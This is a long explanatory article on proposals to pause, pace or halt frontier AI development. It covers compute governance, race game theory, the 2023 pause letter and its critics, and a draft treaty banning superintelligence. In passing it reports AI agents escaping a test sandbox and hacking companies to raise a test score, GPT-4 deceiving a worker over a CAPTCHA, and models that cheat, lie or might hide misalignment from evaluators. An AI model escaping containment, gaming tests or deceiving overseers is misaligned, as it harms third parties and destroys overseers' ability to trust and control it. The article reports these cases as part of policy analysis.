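# Pausing or Slowing AI Development: The Case For, the Case Against, and the View That Human Conditions Should Come First

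## What pausing, pacing and augmentation mean, and what is in dispute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked all developers to pause for six months. Since then researchers, campaigners, legislators and, most recently, the heads of some of those companies have proposed plans to stop or slow the work. Some opponents of these plans think delay would mean more deaths and less wealth. Others think speed is the wrong concern and focus instead on who owns AI, how well society can defend itself, or the condition of the people who use it.

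### How developers build a frontier model

The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, or weight, that a computer can adjust. During training, the network produces an output, an algorithm measures how far off it is, and the computer adjusts the weights slightly so that the next attempt is better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of this process. Developers first gather and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. Pre-training on that data takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward it for good answers. When someone uses the finished model (engineers call this inference), it can also use extra computing to work through a problem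 step by step before it answers. By early 2026, a growing share of the improvement came from post-training and this extra computing, and less came from size alone.

Computing power is the input to AI development that governments can most easily control. Sastry and colleagues (2024) give four reasons in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Large training clusters are hard to hide because they fill big data centres and use a great deal of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips, whereas it is much harder to keep people away from data or algorithms. Computing comes in units that inspectors can count. And a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. Training computation is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. The largest training runs probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOPs in 2025, according to the blog Inside Privacy's summary of the safety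 report.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that a government wanting to keep a dangerous model out of circulation does best to act before anyone has trained it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but a few can run the finished model, and the weights of the leading downloadable models fit into about a terabyte. Once a model has been trained, it may be impossible to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

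Limiting computing is becoming a weaker way to control AI development because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. The estimates that Barnett collects range from a threefold to a sixtyfold saving each year. Matching a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take roughly 10²⁵ FLOP in two years at the slowest of these rates, and less than 3 × 10²² at the fastest. A fixed ceiling on training would therefore allow stronger and stronger models unless officials kept lowering it or also restricted research into efficiency, which is much more intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes Hooker's objection that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted" because the relation between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

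Most advocates of slowing AI development are mainly concerned about a failure of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Training does not guarantee alignment, because it rewards whatever behaviour scores well, and that may differ from what the developer wanted. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

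Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger successors, would make such failures harder to catch. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks it has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he attributes a sharp acceleration since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. If AI speeds up research on capabilities more than research on control, developers will understand each generation of systems less well than the last.

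AI systems already write most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, brought major gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work. By November, Amodei was describing AI as surpassing people "in domain after domain" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

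### What would stop, for whom, and until when

People use "pause", "halt" and "slowdown" loosely, and a good many quarrels come from that. The three proposals differ as follows.

| | What stops | Whom it binds | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training of models above some level | One company, one country's companies, or all developers | A date, or a condition that its authors set beforehand |
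| Halt | Development of superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | In effect, every country with the means to try | Stated conditions only, with no date |
| Pacing | Nothing outright; capabilities improve more slowly | One company, one country's companies, or all developers | Often no fixed point; the limit can move with evidence about safety |

The 2023 letter was a call for a pause with an end date. The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), is a call for a halt. Its signatories want a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Such conditions are hard to apply because someone has to decide when a consensus exists. Pacing has the same difficulty. In a letter on the New York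 State Assembly website (2026), state lawmakers want the labs to coordinate until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability, but there is no agreed way to compare the two.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of draft rules from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, shows most clearly what pacing might look like in practice. One rule would require a company to devote at least 70% of its computing to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Another would forbid using any model in AI research until nine months after its training finished. A third would cap the estimated risk of catastrophe at, for example, 1% a month. If the first rule reserved 100% of computing for customers, no training could happen and pacing would become a pause. The group lists a temporary pause as its simplest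 option for pacing. Amodei, however, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Whether slowing is enough depends on whether developers can detect danger while they continue building. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 does not help much and the sensible thing is to stop the car. Amodei believes developers can detect danger because today's models are capable enough for researchers to study them for signs of misalignment, so an extra year or two of that work would teach people a lot.

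Barnett argues that slowing AI development would mostly need policing as strict as stopping it, at least for governments that want high assurance. Either way, someone must know where the chips are and what they are being used for, and each country must be able to check the other. The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* describes a scheme that would be easier to police, in which labs would leave a lengthening minimum gap between public releases. Anyone can check a release date, but a company could keep improving its models and using them in-house between releases, and in-house use is what drives recursive self-improvement.

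### Why developers hesitate to slow alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose to slow down or race, with these invented payoffs. If both slow down, each gets 6. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, each gets 4. Now suppose that racing by either or both could cause an accident that leaves both with nothing. The table gives the expected payoffs.

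| | No accident risk | 10% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races alone | Racer 10, other 2 | Racer 9, other 1.8 | Racer 5, other 1 |
| Both race | 4 each | 3.6 each | 2 each |

At a 10% risk, A does better by racing whether B slows (9 versus 6) or races (3.6 versus 1.8). The same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 3.6, although both would get 6 if they slowed.

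At a 50% risk, A's best choice now depends on what B does. If B slows, A gets 6 by slowing and 5 by racing. If B races, A still does better by racing, which gives 2 rather than 1. The same is true for B, so each wants to match the other, and both would rather slow together. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a trust dilemma. With these payoffs, once the risk reaches 40%, racing alone is no longer better for A than slowing together.

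Verification matters in both games, for different reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to slow is worthless without inspection, because whoever breaks it gains 3. If inspectors discover a secret race early enough for the rival to race too, the cheat gets 3.6 instead of 9. Cheating is then worse on average than slowing once the chance of detection passes about 56%. In the assurance game, neither developer wants to cheat if the other is really slowing, but each has to believe that the other is. At a 50% accident risk, A should slow if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. At an 80% risk, 9% confidence is enough. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that inspection of a superintelligence agreement could be far from perfect and still work, because each side needs less assurance the worse a race would be for everyone.

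Sources disagree about which game AI developers are in. Axios called the labs' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) says the same of countries, assuming governments care more about relative power than about absolute safety. Katzke and Futerman think each government would rather stay out of a race to superintelligence if the other did, because of the risks of war, loss of control and damage to its own institutions. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, used made-up payoffs much like these to show that the chance of doom determines which game the players are in. The two sides can therefore accept the same game theory and still disagree about how large the danger is and what winning is worth.

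Whether developers race here depends on the risk they perceive. If A puts the risk at 10% and B puts it at 50%, A races regardless, and B, knowing this, races too, so the less worried developer determines what both do. Roussel and colleagues find a related problem when one developer is ahead. The leader may be frightened enough to prefer a pause, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing.

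When the risk is low enough, there is no dilemma, because both players do better if both are reckless. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), if nothing goes badly wrong, two reckless players earn 68 each over the whole race and two careful ones earn 59 each. Careful play becomes the better joint outcome only when the risk of ruin exceeds about 13%. Someone who thinks AI's dangers are small and its benefits large in effect believes the real risk is below a similar threshold, and so has no reason to want an agreement.

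Even an agreement that both sides want may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries in which the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Chips keep accumulating during the pause (one source of "compute overhang"), so after two years a country that cheated could close the same gap in under six months, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation holds until about month 19, or month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These dates depend on assumed inputs and should not be given much weight. Still, it seems right that a long pause needs better inspection as it goes on, cheaper inspection, or a limit on new chips.

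### Rival accounts of what is wrong

The case for slowing usually starts from the claim that AI is advancing too fast. Amodei, for example, says capabilities should improve slowly enough for work on preventing harm to keep up.

For others, the problem is who controls the technology. Katzke and Futerman point out that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could give a few people, in one company or one security agency, a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. OpenAI, in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, says that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI. A slowdown alone does little to change who controls AI, and it could even protect whoever is ahead when it begins.

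Another possible problem is that society is poorly defended against harm from AI. In a remark quoted by Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers may have to pace AI to give society time "to harden". The remedy is resilience, the ability to absorb or repel harm after AI has spread, which people can support with or without a pause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples such as stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-made content and institutions able to respond to unfamiliar threats.

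A fourth, opposing diagnosis is that technology is advancing too slowly and people die waiting for it. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes this concern seriously. Grace reports the same motive among people reluctant to slow AI, who would die before a delayed utopia arrived, even if the delay made little difference to later generations.

The last diagnosis is that people and institutions are not ready to use such power well, regardless of how fast it arrives or who owns it. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Quartz, Amodei doubted whether our social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield it".

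All five diagnoses can be true together, and Amodei alone has voiced at least three of them. Even "too fast" and "too slow" are compatible if capabilities are advancing faster than alignment while medicine is advancing more slowly than it could. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that safety doesn't have to slow progress, because some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. The diagnoses compete over what to do first. The value of a pause depends on whether anyone uses the time to make models safer, spread control more widely, build defences or fix whatever stops people from using AI well.

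### Augmentation and restoration

Some of the proposed remedies would change people's abilities instead of the speed of AI development. The idea dates back to the early years of the field. *Two computer scientists, two visions* (Markoff, 2024) describes how John McCarthy set up a laboratory near Stanford University in the early 1960s to build a thinking machine, while Douglas Engelbart, on the other side of the campus, worked on computers that would extend the human mind. Engelbart called this "intelligence augmentation". The term "augmentation" now covers two quite different things.

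With AI assistance, a person still does or directs the work and uses AI as a tool. Coding assistants are a familiar example. Some studies cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers who used them finished certain tasks 20–30% faster. Human enhancement raises a person's own abilities above the normal range by genetic, medical or electronic means. Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to connect brains to computers, hoping this would let people keep control of AI systems. Markoff finds this naive because such a close connection could let AI systems control people instead.

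Restoration means repairing the conditions that ordinary abilities need, such as health, attention, education and working institutions. One example is teaching critical thinking to people who never learned it properly or have lost the habit. Markoff wants a whole generation to have such teaching before it relies on machines with no moral compass. Early studies cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggest that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, which would increase the need for this teaching. If relying on them does have this effect, assistance and restoration can conflict, because a tool that helps someone finish a task may leave them less able to judge whether later answers are right.

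## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

Before 2023, people who feared AI might cause human extinction rarely campaigned to slow its development. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, recalls that they thought a global pause was unlikely and planned for a race that they hoped careful companies would lead.

Grace complained in December 2022 that her colleagues had dismissed the idea of slowing AI without examining it. Some of them had worked for more than a decade on designing a reliably good superintelligence, which nobody knew how to do. Yet they thought it wildly ambitious to persuade companies and governments to wait.

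She answered the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology by listing several that people have held back. Few scientists anywhere pursue human cloning, for example, even though governments never explicitly coordinated to stop it. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The vaccine example also supports the case against slowing technology, because it shows how many people can die while officials are being careful.

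Grace thought even a couple of years' delay could be very valuable, since researchers would get more done and both public opinion and relations between countries can change quickly. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant AI lab leaders of the danger would be enough for a decent slowdown. In 2022 she only tentatively supported trying to slow AI down. By November 2026, in *Live disagreements with people around me*, she was calling the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of doing too little.

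### What the signatories asked for

Three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, put the idea to the public. In its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), the signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, about a week old at the time. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue.

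The signatories' main reason was that the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. They worried about propaganda, the loss of jobs (including fulfilling ones) and machines that might eventually outsmart and replace people. They also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to limit the growth of the computing used for new models, and argued that this point had come.

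During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would enforce them. Developers would also help governments set up new regulators, track large stocks of computing power, label AI-made content and make companies liable for harm caused by AI.

Six months was too short for these aims. The signatories wanted safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", and nobody had a method for showing that about a large neural network. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the work on governance would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Taken literally, the proposal was either a short break that would end before the work was done or the start of a much longer stop.

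The threshold was also vague. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the organisers had cited, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute suggested using the total computation in a training run, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4. Some people also doubted that size would remain a good guide to a model's power. Within a month, Sam Altman said the era of giant models was over, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023). A company could therefore have obeyed a limit on training runs and still made its products much more capable.

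More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the time the press reported it, and the total eventually passed 30,000. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, had advised on the text. Fortune (2023) also named Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, among the early signatories. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, some signatures were false, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist.

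Elon Musk's signature attracted the most suspicion. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argues that a limit set exactly at GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI while its rivals, some of whom had signed, caught up. That is a fair point about who would have gained, but it has no bearing on whether larger models were dangerous.

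Many early signatories seem to have treated the letter as a public warning more than as a policy they expected anyone to carry out. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of them for *Why They're Worried*, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope that the labs would stop, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Respondents signed to alert the public, to push regulators to act, or to give developers an excuse for being careful. The sample is small, and those who reply to such an email may differ from those who don't.

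### Four replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. He argued in TIME that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. In his view, the AI would not care about people unless its makers knew how to make it care, and they did not. He also warned that researchers might cross a critical line without noticing, and that they could not learn from the first serious failure because it would kill them. He guessed that solving the problem could easily take 30 years.

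Yudkowsky therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would track every specialised chip sold and cap the computing allowed for training, then lower the cap as algorithms improved. They should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. After readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, he explained that he meant conventional attacks which a nuclear power might answer with nuclear weapons. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan. (Later campaigners turned similar demands into a draft treaty.)

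His argument depends heavily on the claim that the first serious failure will also be the last. If weaker systems fail in similar ways and do less damage, developers can learn from them, and the case for such extreme measures weakens. But studying weaker systems may make developers overconfident if stronger ones fail in new ways or hide their faults until they can act on them.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell objected for nearly the opposite reason. They had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which is listed first in the letter's references. In their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they accused the institute of dwelling on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignoring what companies were already doing. They said companies were exploiting workers, committing massive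 data theft, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They blamed these priorities on longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future.

They also argued that talk of digital minds hides who is responsible, because it blames harm on a machine instead of the people who built and sold it. They proposed making companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products put out. They rejected the idea that the only choice is how fast to develop AI, since the race came from decisions that companies made for profit and that regulators could change.

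The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought the letter raised the right subjects but misidentified the risks. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, on their blog AI Snake Oil, they argued that the hard part of spreading propaganda is reaching an audience, not producing text. They saw a nearer danger in people trusting inaccurate output. CNET, a technology news site, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to shift power from workers to companies more than to abolish all jobs. They worried less about losing control of civilisation than about hackers tricking chatbots into leaking data or taking harmful actions.

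They also thought containment was hopeless. Language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, many people knew how to build them, and a GPT-3-class model already ran on a 2020 laptop. They preferred to regulate each use of AI through product safety and consumer protection law. Their argument against containment is persuasive for small models, which people can copy freely, but weaker against a pause on the largest training runs, which only a few companies could afford.

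Reason's *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* makes a libertarian objection to the signatories' demand that developers be confident of good effects before they build powerful systems. It argues that nobody has such foresight. Forecasters wrongly predicted mass famine in the 1970s, a peak in world oil production in 2006 that would bring war and starvation, and colonies on the moon. The article argues that people learn by trial and error, so it is better to release weaker systems and correct the mistakes. It also says that China would probably not have joined a pause.

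The record of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust confident timetables, including Yudkowsky's. But trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and he denies that they would. On China, the institute answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That may be right, but it would not justify the much longer pause that the signatories' aims required.

### Which present harms a pause would have reduced

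In two of these replies, the critics in effect accuse the letter of misdiagnosing the problem, and one can test that charge by going through the harms they named. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* adds wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography to their lists. The table shows how a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 would likely affect each harm.

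| Harm in 2023 | Likely effect of the pause |
|---|---|
| Wrongful arrests and surveillance | None; police were using other, smaller systems |
| False answers that people trust | None from existing chatbots; possibly a later arrival of more accurate ones |
| Use of artists' work without pay | None; image generators were already on sale and were not the target |
| Low pay for workers who filter toxic text | Little; companies could still buy this work for existing models |
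| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | None from existing tools |
| Chatbots that leak data or obey hackers | None from existing chatbots; some delay to more powerful ones |
| Job losses | A delay of up to six months in those that a stronger model would cause |
| Power in a few companies | Unclear; rivals might have caught up with OpenAI |

The critics were right that the pause itself would have left nearly all of these harms in place. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that stopping new development does nothing about models already in use.

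The criticisms were less fair to the rest of the proposal. Liability, independent audits and labels on AI-made content would all have helped with present harms, and Gebru and colleagues said they agreed with several of the recommendations. In its answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute called discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power serious harms, and said that nobody had to choose between addressing present harms and future ones.

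That is true in principle, but attention is limited, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought "sci-fi worries" had already drawn it away from real risks. The evidence from 2023 is mixed. Two months after the letter, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement about extinction (Goudarzi, 2023) that mentioned none of the harms in the table. By September, however, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found public debate concentrating on the social, political and economic risks, roughly as the critics had wanted.

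Some critics thought that dealing with present harms would also prevent future ones. O'Reilly's *Pause AI?* argues that systems that incorporate human values will not turn the world into paper clips. This assumes that developers can make systems hold such values. The signatories doubted that, and alignment researchers have not worked out how to do it. Later events also weakened the critics' dismissal of loss of control as science fiction. In 2026 there was a small, real case of loss of control when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies.

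### What the laboratories did

No major lab announced a pause in response to the letter. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to one, Mollman reported that week in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (2023).

In April, OpenAI's Altman said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", according to Gizmodo. He called an early version of the letter "sort of silly" for claiming that it was. Tech Newsday's *No GPT-5 yet, Altman says* (2023) reported that training still had not started in June. If Altman was telling the truth, the company with the most powerful model did roughly what the signatories had asked on that one point for at least the first ten weeks after the letter. It had its own reasons for doing so, and nobody outside the company could check whether his account was true.

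A limit on new training runs might cover only a small part of the risk. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* quotes him as saying that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4, with safety issues that the signatories had "totally left out". Altman and the critics at AI Snake Oil agreed at least that the risks would grow even if the underlying model stayed the same.

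Work sped up elsewhere. The Decoder (2023) reported in June that Google DeepMind was developing its Gemini model during the six months. In September, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) cited this among other investments when it compared the supposed pause to a starting gun. Because the signatories had not put a number on their limit, it would have been hard even to show that Gemini exceeded it.

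Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected companies to stop and that they were caught in a "race to the bottom". He still considered the letter a success because it had made fear of AI respectable. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organisers had lost credibility with developers, whose help they would need.

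By the time the six months ran out, politicians had begun to act. The European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings, and Britain was preparing an international summit. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists these events approvingly, but in it the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, points out that no new laws had passed. It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused. ChatGPT was only a few months old when the letter came out, and GPT-4 was newer still. Alexander credits ChatGPT with waking up the public.

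The episode was also a hard test of Grace's guess about lab leaders. Altman and Hassabis both signed the May statement that extinction from AI should be a global priority, and neither stopped building it. Perhaps they were less worried than they appeared, or perhaps they were worried but thought that stopping alone would only let someone else take the lead. If the second explanation is right, persuading leaders one at a time is not enough, because they also need a way to trust each other.

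### Whether a pause in 2023 could have achieved anything

Amodei, who now wants to slow AI down, wrote in September 2026 that the idea "made little sense" in 2023. He asked what anyone would have done with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own, and he thinks they were incapable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models misbehave in complicated ways, so researchers can learn from them.

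Grace had listed a version of this argument in 2022 and thought it could go either way. If people can delay AI by only a limited amount, and safety research goes better with advanced models to study, they should save the delay for later. Suppose the first models worth studying arrive in 2026 and dangerous ones in 2028. A six-month pause in 2023 moves both dates back by six months, so researchers still get only two years with the useful models. A six-month pause in 2027 gives them two and a half years.

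Amodei is mostly right about alignment research, though he overstates how little there was to study. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had documented how testers could prompt it to trick a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out software. This was a sort of deception, though far short of the behaviour seen in 2026.

The best answer to Amodei is that the signatories wanted the time for more than alignment research. They also asked for auditors, regulators, liability rules and a way of tracking computing power, and work on those can begin without an advanced model. Amodei's own 2026 plan depends on outside evaluators and on governments being able to check what other countries are doing. Such institutions take years to build, which means six months was too short but is also a reason to have started early. A sceptic can reply that governments were free to start this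 work without a pause, and some did. A pause would have had the small added benefit of keeping the technology from getting further ahead of them for six months.

How much an early start mattered also depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two with capable models could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. If Lifland is right, a delay that comes only late in AI development will be too short by itself, and whatever people could have done in 2023 becomes more valuable.

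A pause in 2023 would also have been practice for a later one. Companies would have had to agree on a threshold, let outsiders check that everyone was keeping to it, and settle how to restart. They could have made mistakes while cheating would have done little damage with the models of the time.

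## A treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 letter with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence call for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories would lift the ban only with both strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work was safe and controllable.

The signatories were a more unusual mix than in 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* came out, and the Future of Life Institute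 later counted 134,015.

The institute released a poll with the statement and found that the public generally agreed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*. A later poll's design suggests some caution about such results. In February 2026 pollsters showed 1,004 likely US voters pairs of opposing statements about AI. More than eight in ten favoured human oversight and wanted companies to be held responsible for harm, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Paired statements make people choose a side but don't measure what they would give up for it. The statements were also about general principles, and it is easier to agree with a principle than to go without better AI for decades.

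### The argument for a ban

A month before the statement, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Unless someone stops them, AI companies will build a superintelligence, perhaps within a few years.
2. With anything like present methods, they cannot choose what goals it will have.
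3. A superintelligence with goals of its own could kill everyone, and probably would.
4. Its makers are not on course to solve this beforehand, and they could not correct it afterwards.
5. So nobody, anywhere, should build one until people understand far better how to do it.

Some people doubt that superintelligence is close, because neural networks need far more examples than people do to learn the same thing, and because a shortage of computing power might stop AI-run research from speeding itself up. But Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), pointed out that developers had got past every supposed barrier within a couple of years. He added that the demand for data matters less in AI research, where machines can generate as much as they need.

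The claim about goals rests on how training works. Developers don't write a model's goals into it, and they can't read them off its weights. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) point to models that cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. But developers may not need full control. Today's models do a lot of useful work despite their faults, and slightly better ones might help to align their successors. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI clever enough to solve the alignment problem would also be clever enough to be dangerous if misaligned. That is a good reason not to rely on AI to align its successors, though it doesn't show that the approach will fail.

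Whether an AI with strange goals would cause human extinction is harder to assess. Scher and colleagues think an AI might kill people to stop them building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. But an AI that cared about people even slightly could spare them without giving up much, and one that was unsure of winning might prefer to bargain. Both sides are mostly guessing about whether a real superintelligence would have such a reason to hold back.

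Companies might learn enough from weaker models' failures to solve the problem beforehand, unless the models hide their faults. Kokotajlo thinks a clever misaligned model might hide them deliberately, in which case a run of good test results would be poor evidence of safety.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments don't have to accept all of this, because even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain should accept almost any treaty that might work, but at 10% the benefits people would forgo and the dangers of the treaty itself matter much more.

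### The draft agreement

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called for an international ban, and in November 2025 Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft treaty for one, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It had at least one precedent, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

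The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The two would form an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed and could amend the treaty without a vote by the other members. A technical body under the council would run inspections and revise the limits. In an emergency, its head could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Members could own AI chips under supervision, while countries that stayed out would normally be unable to buy them.

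The rules for training depend on how much computing a run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs the consent of US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
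| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are very low. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Under the treaty, people could keep using those models, but nobody could train another like them. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous model.

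To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, a common Nvidia AI chip. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes a machine TSMC needs.

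Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. With the methods of 2025, training a model needed much faster connections between chips than running one, so linking the chips with slow cables would let people use AI but not train it. Where no check was good enough, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

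### Why the draft restricts research too

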